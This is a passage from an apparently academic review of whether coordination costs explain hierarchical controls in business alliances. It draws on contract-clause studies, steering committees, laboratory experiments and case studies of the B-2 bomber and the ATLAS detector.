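A decisive study would begin before the partners chose a legal form. Researchers would ask the engineers and project managers how often they expected to change their work in response to the other side, how much of the plan they could settle in advance, and how much harm a mismatch would do. Other people in each firm, such as those responsible for intellectual property, would estimate what a dishonest partner could gain. Asking different people would reduce the risk that one worried manager rates everything high. Gulati and colleagues also recommend interviews and surveys to find out how firms weigh coordination problems against the risk of a dishonest partner, though in discussing the choice of partners.

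The sample would need many alliances whose partners pose little threat to each other but have a lot of work to coordinate. Examples might be a manufacturer and a public laboratory that does not compete with it, or firms that sell in unrelated markets. If the coordination argument is right, these partners should choose stronger controls when their tasks are more interdependent. If partners use hierarchy only to protect themselves from each other, interdependence should not affect that choice.

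A study would need many such alliances, because joint ventures are uncommon. Suppose that 6.5% of loosely coupled alliances between low-risk partners become joint ventures, the same share as in Sampson's smaller sample, and that tight coupling doubles this to 13%. A researcher would need about 320 alliances of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Sampson's smaller sample contained only 232 alliances across all levels of risk.

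Researchers could also separate the effect of coordination costs from that of fear of leakage by studying a sudden change that affected only one of them. A court ruling that strengthened patents could reduce the fear of leakage without changing the tasks. A common software standard could make two firms' work easier to fit together without making their secrets much safer. Researchers could compare the alliance forms that affected firms chose before and after the change with those chosen by similar, unaffected firms. Partners might respond to the change by taking on more or less joint work, so the data would also have to include earlier proposals for the alliance and failed negotiations.

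To tell whether partners with heavy coordination needs wanted common ownership or only a way to make decisions, researchers would need data on each alliance's actual controls as well as its legal form. Classifying alliances only as contracts or joint ventures ignores differences in how they were run. One joint venture that Sampson describes, between SICPA Industries and Flex Products, could assign work to its parents only by a unanimous vote of a committee with equal numbers from each side. Some of the contractual alliances also had joint development teams or committees. A better data set would show who could change the work plan, who could break a deadlock, who employed the staff and who could reassign them.

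Finally, the study would have to follow each project and record its delays, repeated work and disputes. If partners who expected heavy coordination chose stronger controls but had as many of these problems as similar partners without such controls, their expectations would explain why they chose hierarchy, but the study would not show that hierarchy helped.

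## Evidence from alliance contracts and steering committees

An alliance's contract often shows who can change the work plan or break a deadlock, which its legal form does not. If partners without shared ownership give each other these powers by contract, coordination costs could explain why partners want hierarchical controls without explaining why some also want equity.

### How a contract creates authority

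*Alliance Contractual Design* (Ariño and Reuer, 2004) reviews research on alliance contracts, which are hard to study because companies rarely disclose them. A typical contract divides the work, allocates decision rights and sets out how the partners will settle disputes. The invented terms below would suit the two AI companies in the third year of their detector project.

| Type of clause | Invented terms |
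|---|---|
| Task schedule | Company 1 delivers new test models on the first Monday of each month. Company 2 returns the detector's errors within ten days. |
| Reporting duty | Each company reports in writing every two weeks, and gives two days' notice if it cannot follow the plan. |
| Joint committee | Three people from each company meet monthly and may change the schedule, the tests and the division of work. |
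| Escalation | If the committee cannot agree within a week, the two research directors have another week to settle the matter. |
| Tie-breaking vote | If the directors also fail, company 1 decides about the test models and company 2 about the detector. |

Real contracts contain clauses of all these kinds. According to Ariño and Reuer, a dispute usually goes from operational managers to senior managers, then to an outsider who can help, and finally to mediation or arbitration. The contract may also require a minimum number of formal meetings and specify which level of management can approve a change. *Successful partnering drug development*, a set of law-school slides, describes how a large drug-development collaboration may have separate committees for development, manufacturing and intellectual property.

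Law Insider's *Common use of Steering Committee Clause in Contracts*, a page from an online library of contract terms, includes a clause from an agreement between the biotechnology company Xencor and a manufacturer. If the two chief executives cannot agree about the product or the process, Xencor's chief executive makes a final and binding decision. That decision cannot cover the manufacturer's plant or production slots, or impose expenses or obligations not foreseen in the agreement.

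A licence quoted in Law Insider's *Decision of the hearing officer* also divides authority by subject. The licensee makes the final decision on operational matters that concern only its territory. By contrast, a clause in Law Insider's *Final Decision-Making Authority* generally forbids any action on a disputed matter until both parties agree. This protects each partner from unwelcome decisions but does not resolve deadlocks.

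Powers of this kind are common in alliances without equity. Ariño and Reuer cite a 1998 study by Josh Lerner and Robert Merges, who found 25 types of control right in 200 biotechnology contracts, with an average of 9.3 per contract. Practitioners thought the most important were rights to manage the work, such as running the clinical trials and controlling manufacturing.

Some contracts also contain terms that no court would enforce, such as the business plans Michael Ryall and Rachelle Sampson found. These plans give a partner little legal protection, but both sides can still use them to know what to expect and when. This suggests that firms write contracts partly to coordinate, although a written plan may also make it more embarrassing to break a promise.

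### Separating coordination from enforcement

Researchers have to sort contract clauses by purpose to find out whether coordination clauses follow a different pattern from protective ones. Reuer and Ariño (2005), in *Contractual Complexity in Strategic Alliances*, surveyed managers about 88 alliances that Spanish firms had formed between 1986 and 1992. They asked which of eight provisions each contract included, then used factor analysis, a method of finding items that tend to occur together, and found that the provisions fell into two groups.

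| Group | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Partner control | Confidentiality, no use of proprietary information after the alliance ends, termination, arbitration, lawsuits |
| Operations control | Regular written reports, prompt notice of departures from the agreement, the right to audit records |

Firms used more partner-control provisions when they had invested in assets that would be hard to use elsewhere, when the alliance had a fixed end date, and when it was strategically important. Hard-to-redeploy assets and strategic importance had no clear effect on operations-control provisions, and a fixed end date made these less common. Firms with more to lose therefore asked for more legal protection but not more reporting, which fits the view that the two kinds of provisions serve different purposes. However, the survey did not measure how closely the partners' tasks depended on each other, so it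 cannot show that interdependence leads to more reporting.

The names of the groups also need to be read with care. In *Strategic alliance contracts* (2007), Reuer and Ariño again found two dimensions, which they called enforcement and coordination. The provisions on reports, notice and audits, which they had described in 2005 as monitoring tools, thus correspond to what later research treats as coordination. Honest partners would want regular reports and early warning of a change of plan, but they would have much less use for an audit by outside accountants.

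Auditing was also the only provision whose use differed significantly between alliances with and without equity. It appeared in 82% of contracts with equity and 26% of those without. Ariño and Reuer report the same pattern in 66 German telecommunications alliances, where the figures were 44% and 11%. Partners may audit a jointly owned company simply because it has its own accounts. Whatever the reason, the clearest contractual difference associated with equity has little to do with coordinating tasks.

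The lack of a significant difference in the other seven provisions is weak evidence that alliances with and without equity use them equally often. The Spanish sample contained about 38 alliances with equity and 50 without. A provision found in about half the contracts would have to be roughly 21 percentage points more common in one group for a standard test to detect the difference. A checklist also counts a one-line clause the same as a detailed procedure, and Reuer and Ariño mention one contract with 17 pages on termination alone.

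Other research links contracts to both protection and coordination. Gulati and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Thomas Mellewigt, Anoop Madhok and Antoinette Weibel to support the claims that firms write more protective contracts when they have invested in specialised assets, and that they choose more formal governance when a coordination failure would be expensive. The second claim would hold even if the partners trusted each other.

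### What partners write down after working together

Partners use contracts to coordinate their work as well as to prevent cheating, so growing trust need not make the contracts shorter. *Learning to contract* (Mayer and Argyres, 2004) followed 11 contracts that the same two companies in the personal computer industry signed between 1989 and 1997. As the companies learned from earlier problems, they added clauses on delivery dates, on how to report technical problems, and on how different parts of a system affected one another. The aim was "better information flow between the parties, so as to avoid coordination failures," according to a passage quoted in *Choice and Performance of Governance Mechanisms* (Hoetker and Mellewigt, 2004).

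In this case the contract recorded what had gone wrong and how to avoid it. The companies learned gradually, mostly from problems they had already met, and showed little foresight. This fits poorly with the idea that partners choose controls because they anticipate coordination costs, since these two companies seem to have discovered many of the costs first and written the clauses afterwards. But the case covers a single relationship, chosen for the detail it offered rather than because it was typical.

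Vanneste and Puranam (2010), in *Repeated Interactions and Contractual Detail*, looked for the same kind of learning in a survey of information technology procurement contracts. They analysed parts of the contract separately, because experience should help most with those specific to the task. Gulati and colleagues report that coordination clauses increased with the partners' experience of each other, while cooperation clauses, which deal with cheating and shirking, did not. One likely reason is that lawyers can copy standard protective terms between contracts, but only people who know the work can describe well how its parts fit together.

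This is among the best evidence that contracts are useful to partners who already trust each other. The partners used what they had learned to write a more detailed plan, even though growing trust should reduce the demand for protection. Still, a buyer and supplier of information technology may have a simpler relationship than two firms doing joint research.

Reuer and Ariño found the opposite among Spanish alliances, where partners that had worked together before used fewer operations-control provisions, while their use of partner-control provisions did not change. Both results can be true, since experience may help partners write down a technical interface but make a fortnightly report unnecessary because the managers already call each other. The two studies also counted different things, and only about a fifth of the Spanish alliances were between firms that had allied before. Together,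 the studies suggest that familiar partners still need to coordinate but may do so through either written terms or habit.

Planning tasks in detail does not seem to remove the need for contingency plans. *Complementarity and evolution of contractual provisions* (2007) finds that, in 386 technology contracts, detailed task descriptions and contingency plans tend to go together. Describing a task carefully may reveal more ways it could go wrong.

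Some knowledge is too hard to specify for this approach to work well. Hoetker and Mellewigt point out that partners can more realistically set a date for delivering a generator than for one partner to master what the other has taught it. They studied German telecommunications alliances in 2001 and found that firms relied more on contracts when the alliance depended on physical assets, and more on joint teams, direct contact between managers, committees and similar arrangements when it depended on knowledge. These arrangements improved performance in alliances based on knowledge but harmed it in those based on physical assets, perhaps because they take up a lot of managers' time. Tightly coupled research depends mostly on knowledge, so a schedule and a reporting duty are unlikely to be enough for it.

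### Clauses, conflict and performance

A survey of 171 research alliances in Germany tested whether coordination clauses help by questioning both partners. One partner reported which clauses the contract contained and how well the alliance had performed, while the other reported how much conflict there had been and how interdependent the partners were. Using two informants reduced the risk that one manager's unhappiness would skew every answer.

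The researchers counted four control clauses, on confidentiality, later use of proprietary information, termination and lawsuits, but only two coordination clauses, on regular written reports and prompt notice of departures from the agreement. After adjusting for other differences between the alliances, they found that each additional control clause was associated with 0.39 more points on a seven-point conflict scale, and each additional coordination clause with 0.48 fewer. Alliances with more conflict performed worse, and conflict statistically accounted for the whole link between clauses and performance. When the researchers added all six clauses together, the relationship with conflict disappeared, so a simple measure of contract length can hide the opposite associations of the two types of clause.

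Most of the extra conflict appeared in contracts with an above-average number of control clauses. For coordination, the largest difference was between contracts with no such clause and those with one.

Control clauses were associated with less additional conflict when partners were highly interdependent, possibly because clear rules made each side's behaviour easier to predict. The researchers expected coordination clauses to be especially helpful in the same alliances, but found no clear evidence of this. Coordination clauses also reduced conflict less in industries that changed quickly. These results count against a simple version of the coordination argument, in which formal procedures should help most when the work is tightly coupled and hard to plan.

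The measures were rather crude, though. The measure of interdependence was based on the alliance's goals, with the most weight on goals such as joint development, so it did not record how often the partners had to adjust to each other. A fixed reporting schedule is also a poor tool for constant adjustment, and the survey had no questions about committees that could change the plan. All the answers cover a single period. Partners who expected trouble may have insisted on more control clauses, although three statistical checks showed no sign that this explained the results.

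Coordination clauses were nevertheless more common in alliances with high interdependence, while control clauses were more common in those with modest interdependence. Firms thus appear to have used these clauses where Gulati and Singh's argument would predict, even if the benefits did not follow the same pattern.

### What steering committees are for

A steering committee comes closer to hierarchy than a reporting duty does, because its members can decide what happens next. Reuer and Devarakonda (2012) found in *Beyond contracts* that committees in alliances without equity had well-defined authority, oversight responsibilities and several other key characteristics of hierarchy. Partners created these committees to monitor each other when effort was hard to observe or know-how might leak, and to coordinate when their tasks were more interdependent.

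None of the alliances in these studies involves shared ownership, so a link between coordination needs and committees cannot be an effect of equity, as it could be in comparisons between joint ventures and contracts. In *Administrative mechanisms in alliance governance*, Devarakonda found that biopharmaceutical alliances were more likely to have a committee if the other partner could appropriate the firm's technology, if the technology was uncertain, or if the alliance required a lot of coordination. Devarakonda's later work with Reuer, like Williamson's, stresses the need for coordinated adaptation. In *Mechanisms of Hybrid Governance*, Reuer and Devarakonda (2013) argue that committees help partners guide their work, deal with events the contract did not foresee, and calm disagreements before they grow.

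Coordination and the fear of leakage therefore both predict contractual authority, but they are hard to separate completely, for the same reason as in studies of joint ventures.

The effects of committees also suggest that they serve both purposes. Devarakonda and Reuer (2018), in *Knowledge sharing and safeguarding in R&D collaborations*, found that committees helped knowledge flow between partners within the scope of the alliance. They also protected firms against misappropriation, particularly when a partner had both the incentive and the ability to exploit the knowledge. A single committee can plausibly do both. If engineers send their requests through it, its members can find the right person to answer and also notice requests unrelated to the project.

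Honest partners would value the first job more than the second, but they might still care about leakage. *When friends are near foes* (2024) considers knowledge that escapes to a firm's rivals because they are located near its partner, and proposes a steering committee to manage the risk. Former employees or shared suppliers may pass on information without any deceit by the partner. Companies that trust each other completely could therefore still keep some protective controls, because they may not trust everyone their partner deals with.

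A committee that decides by consensus can get stuck when its members disagree. In *Hybrid administrative interfaces*, Hanisch, Reuer and colleagues (2024) studied how biopharmaceutical partners handle this. Partners were more likely to delegate decisions to a committee when they had joint coordination concerns. They were more likely to let one partner decide after a disagreement when a stalemate would be costly or the stakes were high. Partners with this arrangement work as equals most of the time and switch to something like a chain of command when they cannot agree.

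Among the contract studies, this is the most specific support for the idea that coordination calls for authority. But if deadlock is the problem, the partners need only someone who can end it, and that person doesn't have to intervene for most of the project. This need doesn't depend on dishonesty, since honest teams can deadlock too.

These committee studies all come from closely related groups of researchers or from similar high-technology settings, and most concern drugs. Drug development has recognised stages and a regulator whose requirements both partners must meet. That probably makes it easier than in open-ended research to decide in advance which committee will make which decisions.

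### From contracts to equity

Partners can evidently create authority, reporting and dispute settlement by contract. We could conclude that coordination costs explain hierarchical controls but never equity only if these contractual controls worked about as well as those of a joint venture. Most of the evidence is about whether the controls exist rather than how well they work.

Selection may bias this evidence, because studies of committees in alliances without equity include only partners who thought a contract would be enough. Those with the greatest coordination needs may have formed joint ventures instead, which would leave them out of the sample. In the German survey, coordination clauses were more common in alliances with minority equity than in others, though one might expect them to be less common if equity were enough to handle coordination. These alliances may have had more to coordinate,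 in which case the partners used both equity and contract clauses.

Defenders of equity can reply that a joint venture has its own staff, its own budget and authority over unforeseen cases, all of which a committee usually lacks. Gulati and colleagues mention dedicated staff and robust authority among the advantages of a joint venture. The argument about staff is the strongest. In Ariño and Reuer's outline of typical contract terms, questions such as how many managers each parent supplies, what qualifications they need and who pays them arise only for equity alliances. Firms can lend people to a joint project by contract, but those people's promotion usually still depends on their original employer, as it did for the programmers in Srikanth and Puranam's study.

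Money is a less persuasive reason for joint ownership. The tie-breaking vote in the Xencor clause cannot impose new expenses, so it is of little use when the best solution costs more. But partners who trusted each other could, without owning a company together, put money into a common fund and let the committee spend it.

Committees and joint ventures differ more basically in how they handle unforeseen cases. Normally, a committee has authority over the subjects listed in the contract, while the management of a joint venture can decide anything within the company's business unless the parents have reserved the decision for themselves. Economists call this authority over unlisted matters residual control. It is valuable in research because the most important decision may concern something nobody foresaw when the contract was signed.

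Partners can narrow this gap by giving the committee authority over everything they have not explicitly excluded. Honest partners have less reason to fear such a broad clause. A joint venture does not always give anyone usable residual control either. Ariño and Reuer note that parents with equal shares need special provisions to break deadlocks, so they have to solve by contract the same problem that a steering committee has. Drug companies often rely on a simpler device, the right to end the alliance, and they negotiate hard for it because they doubt that any contract can cover every contingency. That right protects a company from a bad project, but it does not help partners who want to continue decide how to do so.

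Whether equity is worth its cost then depends on how many decisions fall outside the committee's authority. Suppose a project requires 50 changes of plan a year and the committee can approve 45 of them. The other five go back to the parent companies, and each costs $100,000 in delay and negotiation. If a joint venture could settle four of those five itself, it would save $400,000 a year, and honest partners should form one only if it cost less than that to run. Now suppose closer coupling doubles the number of changes to 100, but the committee can approve all the extra ones. The committee would be much busier and might need full-time staff, but a joint venture would still save $400,000 a year.

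Devarakonda argued that whether an investor in a minority equity alliance receives a seat on its partner's board depends on the need to guard against opportunism and to protect the partner's proprietary knowledge. Biotechnology data supported this argument, whereas the use of steering committees depended on coordination needs as well. A board seat is not the same as joint management of a project, so the comparison is only weak evidence about full joint ventures. But it fits a division of labour in which partners use contracts to run the work and ownership rights mainly to guard against being cheated.

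## Laboratory experiments on coordination between groups

Firms in real alliances chose each other and have some reason to be wary. In a laboratory, the researcher decides who works with whom and what each person earns. If everyone earns more when the joint task goes well and nobody can gain at another's expense, cheating cannot explain the remaining failures. Few experiments remove conflict of interest so completely, so interpreting each result requires knowing what participants were paid for.

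### Two pairs with different words for the same picture

Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, came closest to removing it. They formed "firms" of two students, a manager and an employee, who each had the same 16 pictures of offices. In every round, the experimenter showed the manager eight of the pictures in order. The manager described them in any words, and the employee had to pick them out in the same order. Both students earned more for a faster round, such as 80 cents each for 60 seconds and 50 cents each for 150 seconds. They swapped roles after every round.

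The pairs' first descriptions of the pictures were long. One pair began by listing three people, their clothes and hair, and the charts on two computer screens, but after several rounds they just said "PowerPoint". Another pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor who had taught them both. By the twentieth round, these private names had made the pairs about five times as fast.

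The researchers then merged two pairs. One person from the acquiring pair became the permanent manager and described the pictures to two employees at once, the manager's old partner and a newcomer from the other pair. The fourth person took no further part. Each employee earned money for their own speed, and the manager earned the average of their earnings.

| Stage | Average time per round |
|---|---|
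| First round | 249 seconds |
| Last five rounds before the merger | 52 seconds |
| First round after the merger | 130 seconds |
| First five rounds after the merger | 111 seconds |
| Next five rounds | 61 seconds |

All 11 merged groups were slower in their first five rounds than the pairs had been in their last five. In the first round after the merger, the newcomers took 146 seconds, and even the managers' old partners took 114. Group size does not explain the slowdown, because five control groups that had one manager and two employees from the start were as fast as the pairs over 20 rounds.

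In one merged group, the manager's pair had named a picture after the coffee mugs on a table, while the newcomer's pair had named it after a cupboard at the back. The newcomer found the right picture but asked about the cupboard to make sure. The manager, by now annoyed, told her to look for the mugs, which delayed them further, although neither had anything to gain from this.

This is the clearest experimental evidence that coordination can fail even when people want the same result. It gives much less support to the idea that hierarchy solves the problem. From its first round, the merged group had a single manager who was free to decide what to call each picture, and it still lost time. Weber and Camerer did not test two pairs working together as equals, so we can't tell whether the manager shortened or lengthened the delay.

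### How much of the cost people foresaw

Before the merger, everyone saw all the earlier times of both pairs and then forecast the average time for the next ten rounds. The researchers promised the person who would drop out $10 for a forecast within 3 seconds of the actual average, or $4 for one within 20 seconds.

The average forecast was 69 seconds a round, and the actual average was 86. Of the 43 forecasts, 33 were too optimistic. The pairs had been taking 52 seconds, so people expected on average to lose 17 seconds a round but lost 34, twice as much.

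Gulati and Singh's argument depends on partners anticipating coordination costs when they choose the form of their alliance. These students underestimated the cost of integrating two groups under one manager, even though they had just done the task 20 times, which is more direct experience of the work than most people who negotiate alliances have. The same mistake could lead companies to integrate too readily, so it does not simply mean that partners will choose too little hierarchy.

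The merger also saved the work of one manager. Before it, four people needed 52 seconds each to complete two sets of pictures, or 208 person-seconds in all. The merged group of three would use the same amount of labor if it finished in 69 seconds, which was also the average forecast. It used 333 person-seconds a round at first and 183 in the last five rounds. At the later pace, it would have offset the extra labor of the early rounds by about the thirtieth round after the merger. A common manager could therefore reduce total labor, but only if the project is long enough.

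The slowdown also affected what people thought of each other. The acquired employees rated their old manager's ability at 6.7 out of 9 and their new manager's at 4.8. The managers' old partners rated the newcomers below the managers, even though they recognised the newcomers had a harder job. Gulati and colleagues warned that partners may mistake poor coordination for shirking, and in this experiment people mistook it for incompetence in a task that lasted only a few minutes a round.

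Companies have more ways to prevent such a slowdown than these students had. A couple of participants asked for a few minutes to talk before the merged rounds, and a company with a budget for joint training could give its staff several weeks. But a company's vocabulary covers far more than 16 pictures, and its staff may defend their own methods because their status or jobs depend on them. Weber and Camerer deliberately left out this kind of resistance. Their result is therefore good evidence that companies face such coordination costs, but a poor guide to how large those costs are.

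### Talking and payoffs in simulated alliances

In *The Role of Incentives and Communication in Strategic Alliances*, Agarwal, Croson and Mahoney (2010) varied what partners could earn and whether they could talk. They put 405 business students into 81 alliances of five firms each. In every period, each firm received 20 units of resources. It could keep them, at a value of 1,000 experimental dollars per unit, or put some into a common pool. Firms could also take units out of the pool.

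The pool started with 100 units. If it reached 150, every firm received a bonus. A third of the pool then disappeared, so a successful alliance started the next period with 100 units again. The five firms therefore had to add 50 units each period, for example 10 each, at a total cost of 50,000 dollars.

With high bonuses, a firm that expected the other four to give 10 units each did best to give 10 too. It would earn at least $45,000, compared with $20,000 if it kept everything and the alliance missed its target. But if the others held back, the firm lost whatever it gave. Every firm also preferred that the others give more. The experiment therefore combines a pure coordination problem (whether to expect the others to contribute) with a conflict over who should contribute.

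| Bonuses | Total value of bonuses | Periods that succeeded without chat | Periods that succeeded with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| High for all five firms | 190,000 | 27% | 59% |
| High for three, low for two | 120,000 | 10% | 22% |
| Low for all five firms | 23,000 | 0% | Not tested |

When bonuses were high for everyone, a chat box more than doubled the success rate, although nobody could enforce promises made in it. Over the 11 periods, success rates rose with chat but hardly changed without it, partly because chat let people recover from mistakes. In one alliance, a member admitted an error and gave 15 units in the next round to win back the others' trust.

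Giving all five firms a high bonus, instead of only three, raised the success rate by 17 percentage points without chat and by 37 with chat. Chat raised the success rate by 31 points when all five had a high bonus, but by only 12 when two had little to gain, so it helped more when the firms' interests were already fairly close. Every alliance with low bonuses failed, but this is weak evidence about coordination because the bonuses were worth less than the contributions needed to earn them.

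Even with chat and high bonuses, the alliances failed in about 41% of periods. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that some members still doubted that the others would contribute. A leader who could set each firm's contribution might have removed that doubt, but so might a binding contract, and the experiment included neither. The firms also knew exactly how many units they needed, whereas partners in tightly coupled research have to work out what to contribute as well as whether the others will contribute.

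*Behavioral Aspects of Communication in Organizations*, a 2020 review of experiments, finds that communication improves coordination within firms more generally. It may not be enough between firms that compete. *Competition, formal governance and trust in alliances* covers 1,009 simulated alliances, some with termination clauses, under different degrees of competition. Trust complemented these clauses, especially when competition was strong.

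Talking would probably help real rivals less than it helped the students. The students only had to type into a chat box, whereas a company's lawyers may restrict what its engineers can tell a competitor, and managers who promise resources may fail to get them from their own budget committee. But lawyers can also make a promise legally binding, which the students could not do.

### Habits that survive an acquisition

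In *Spillovers Across Organizational Architectures*, Agarwal, Anand and colleagues (2012) tested whether an acquisition gives partners a fresh start, as it should if shared ownership solves coordination problems. They put 213 business students into 71 groups of three. In each group, two students ran the divisions of one firm and the third ran a separate firm. After three periods, the two-division firm acquired the other, and all three managers shared profits for eight more periods. Joint production paid only if total investment reached a threshold that no manager could reach alone.

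The groups differed only in what happened before the acquisition. In some, the third manager had already invested in joint production with the other two, and in some, the third manager could chat with them. The researchers then compared each group's odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) after the acquisition.

| Contact before the acquisition | Groups | Odds of success afterwards, relative to no contact |
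|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1.0 |
| Chat only | 12 | 1.5 |
| Joint investment only | 14 | 0.4 |
| Joint investment and chat | 25 | 1.0 |

Managers who had invested together without talking (third row) did worse than strangers, even though both now had the same owner and the same incentives. Their odds of success were 0.4 times those of groups with no earlier contact. If those groups succeeded 60% of the time, these managers would have succeeded about 36% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain this by the competitive habits that managers form when they can see each other's choices but not the reasons for them. The result for chat alone is not clearly different from that for no contact, but across all four arrangements, earlier chat roughly doubled the odds of success.

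The way partners shared the burden also persisted after the acquisition. If the manager of the separate firm had contributed relatively little to successful joint production before it, that manager tended to keep doing so. Groups that could chat had divided the benefits more equally from the start.

Every group went through the acquisition, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of changing ownership. It shows only that the effect of not talking earlier persisted after ownership changed. The 2010 experiment changed the payoffs but not the ownership. Neither experiment therefore directly compares talking with hierarchy. Together they suggest that partners who don't talk beforehand cannot count on a later merger to make up for it.

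This qualifies the advice from Siggelkow and Levinthal's simulation that an organisation facing interdependent choices should begin divided and integrate later. The simulation leaves out people's memory of how other departments treated them. Because people do remember, partners who plan to integrate later have good reason to talk from the beginning, even while they work separately.

The laboratory acquisition was also a weak form of hierarchy, because it changed how the managers shared profits but gave nobody the right to tell the others what to invest. A real acquirer could replace a manager, move staff into one building or impose a budget, and any of these might break old habits faster. However, real partners may have competed for years before a merger, while these managers had only three periods to learn to distrust each other.

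### Who should make the decisions?

In *Communication and behavior in organizations*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2019) gave some groups a central decision-maker. They built their experiment on the model of Alonso and colleagues, in which each of two divisions wants its decision to suit local conditions but also to match the other's. The 238 participants, students at a university in Mexico City, played 15 rounds for money, with new partners in each.

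Each group had two managers, who each knew their own division's local condition, a number between −1 and 1. In the decentralised groups, the managers sent each other a one-number message, and each then made one decision. In the centralised groups, they sent their messages to a third person, who made both decisions and earned the average of the managers' payoffs. Managers lost money when the two decisions differed and when their division's decision didn't fit its local condition. The first kind of loss had a weight of either 25% or 75%, and the second had the rest. Each manager earned money only from their own division, so they had reason to exaggerate their local condition.

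When matching counted for 25%, the centre's two decisions were further apart than those of separate managers, but they fitted local conditions better. In theory, the centre should match the decisions better and separate managers should adapt better to local conditions. When matching counted for 75%, the two structures did not differ clearly in either respect. The centre therefore had no measurable advantage where Gulati and Singh's argument gives most reason to expect one.

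The researchers worked out how much weight people seemed to give to matching, judging by their decisions.

| Who decided | True weight of matching | Weight implied by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate managers | 25% | 52% |
| Separate managers | 75% | 94% |
| Centre | 25% | 3% |
| Centre | 75% | 36% |

Suppose matching counts for 75%, and the centre believes that one division's condition is 0.8 and the other's is −0.4. The best decisions are about 0.25 and 0.15, which nearly match. With the weights that participants used, the centre would choose about 0.39 and 0.01, roughly four times as far apart. The centre controlled both decisions and had a strong incentive to match them, but it fitted each one too closely to its division's condition.

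Evdokimov and Garfagnini suggest that people gave too much weight to whatever they were unsure about. The centre was unsure about local conditions, and each separate manager was unsure what the other would decide. Groups lost 1.90 points a round on average, compared with 0.51 in the model's best equilibrium. Poor use of information accounted for 94% of the difference, and poor communication for 6%.

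To test this explanation, the researchers ran new groups in which everyone could see both local conditions. The true weight on matching was again 75%. The implied weights were 77% for separate managers and 69% for the centre, and neither differed clearly from the true weight. The test was small, with only 30 participants in each arrangement, but it suggests that sharing local information helps under either structure.

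Participants in the experiment sent one number to a stranger, whereas colleagues on a joint project can explain what they need, ask questions and learn over months how far to trust a report. A company can also pay analysts to work out the best compromise. These advantages would help separate managers as well as a centre, so it is hard to say which structure the experiment unfairly favours. However, the experiment's centre was neutral by design, and a joint venture's board may not be.

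## Case studies of tightly coupled joint projects

Laboratory sessions are too short for people to develop the shared tools and habits that real partners rely on. Large engineering and research projects last for years, and participants can describe who settled disagreements and who paid for what. Every such project involves some conflict of interest, so none can show exactly what fully honest partners would do. But these projects show how much tightly coupled work separate organisations have managed to coordinate, and what authority they used.

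### The B-2 bomber

In December 1981, Northrop signed a $9.4 billion contract with the US Air Force to develop the B-2, a bomber that is hard to detect by radar. Northrop was responsible for the overall design and made the front of the centre section. Boeing made the rear of the centre section and the outer wings, and Vought made the wing sections in between. Workers then had to join parts from all over the country to within thousandths of an inch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Building a Bomber*.

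The design work was reciprocal, because a change of shape could affect radar signature, airflow and structure at once. *B-2 Systems Engineering Case Study* (Griffin and Kinnu, 2007) gives the air inlets as an example. Engineers first put a vane in the inlet to hide the engine from radar, but the vane disturbed the airflow and was hard to make. A specialist then proposed a more sharply curved duct that hid the engine without a vane. This also moved the inlet back, so engineers could design it separately from the front of the wing structure.

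In *The Impact of Information Technology on Coordination*, Argyres (1999) asked how four firms could design such an aircraft together, almost entirely by computer, without merging. The firms shared a database of part designs and an advanced system for analysing the structure. Argyres concluded that these systems limited the need for a hierarchical authority by giving the firms a "technical grammar", a set of conventions for communicating about the design. An engineer at one firm could look up the current shape of a neighbouring part instead of asking for it or waiting for a manager to pass it on.

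The shared systems also reduced the risk of cheating. Argyres found that they made performance cheaper to measure and made the firms' investments less specific to the project, which weakened each firm's power to hold up the others. Clemons and Row (1992), in *Information Technology and Industrial Cooperation*, had already argued that information technology has both effects. The B-2 case therefore cannot show how much of the benefit came from easier coordination. The wider pattern is at least consistent with Argyres's account. *Information Technology and Firm Boundaries* studied 549 large firms over eight years and found that those using more information technology became substantially less vertically integrated, doing fewer stages of production themselves.

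Srikanth and Puranam found in the software projects they studied that firms seldom arrive at common tools by themselves. The B-2's design software belonged to Northrop, the lead contractor. A central authority may therefore have helped establish the common system, even if the firms needed fewer orders once they had it.

Considerable authority also remained after that. Griffin and Kinnu, both programme insiders, describe several levels of it.

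| Who decided | What they decided |
|---|---|
| The Air Force programme office | What the aircraft had to be able to do, and whether to relax a requirement or pay to meet it |
| Northrop's programme manager | The overall design and the work plan |
| The chief engineers of Northrop, Boeing, Vought and the Air Force | Design problems that crossed company boundaries, at a one-day meeting every four to six weeks |
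| Task teams with members from the companies and the Air Force | Details of each section or system |

This authority mattered most in February 1983, when a computer model of the whole aircraft revealed a serious flaw. Gusts at low altitude would bend the wings much more than expected, and the control surfaces were in the wrong place to counteract this. Northrop's programme manager ordered a search for a new arrangement of controls, asked experts from all three airframe companies to rethink the structure, and held daily meetings. The new controls required a second hydraulic pump on each engine, and Vought had to make an extra wing segment. Within seven months, the companies and the Air Force had agreed on a new design.

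A shared database lets engineers see the consequences of such a change, but somebody still has to choose among the solutions, each of which shifts work and cost between companies. Equal partners might have reached the same design, but probably more slowly.

The people in charge handled the schedule less well. Authority allowed the partners to change direction together, but it did not give them better foresight. The programme manager wanted to move later milestones back, because suppliers had to redesign items such as landing gear and electrical equipment for the new aircraft. In September 1983, company chief executives and Air Force commanders met and kept the original dates, believing this would be cheapest and fastest. By the main design review in late 1985, engineers had released 90% of the structural drawings but only 20% of the drawings for the other systems. The aircraft first flew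 in July 1989, 18 months late. Griffin and Kinnu think the redesign's effect on these other systems caused at least part of the delay.

Payment rules also affected coordination in this case. The Air Force reimbursed Northrop's costs and added a fee, so the redesign could begin before anyone had agreed on a new price. But many suppliers had to analyse the revised specifications before they could commit to a price, which contributed to a delay of about two months in the documents that fixed the interfaces between parts.

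The companies that built the B-2 did not form an equity joint venture. They spent more than $2.5 billion on buildings and equipment, but the government indemnified them, so they did not need shares in one another as protection. The project therefore illustrates Stinchcombe's point that contracts can reproduce hierarchy. It had authority, standing procedures, cost-based payment and a way to settle disputes, all without common ownership. But a single powerful customer backed the contracts, and most alliances have no such customer.

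### The ATLAS detector

ATLAS is a 45-metre-long particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Physicists used it to help discover the Higgs boson. *Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN* (Tuertscher, Garud and Kumaraswamy, 2014) studies how nearly 3,000 experts from 175 independent institutes developed the detector over 18 years.

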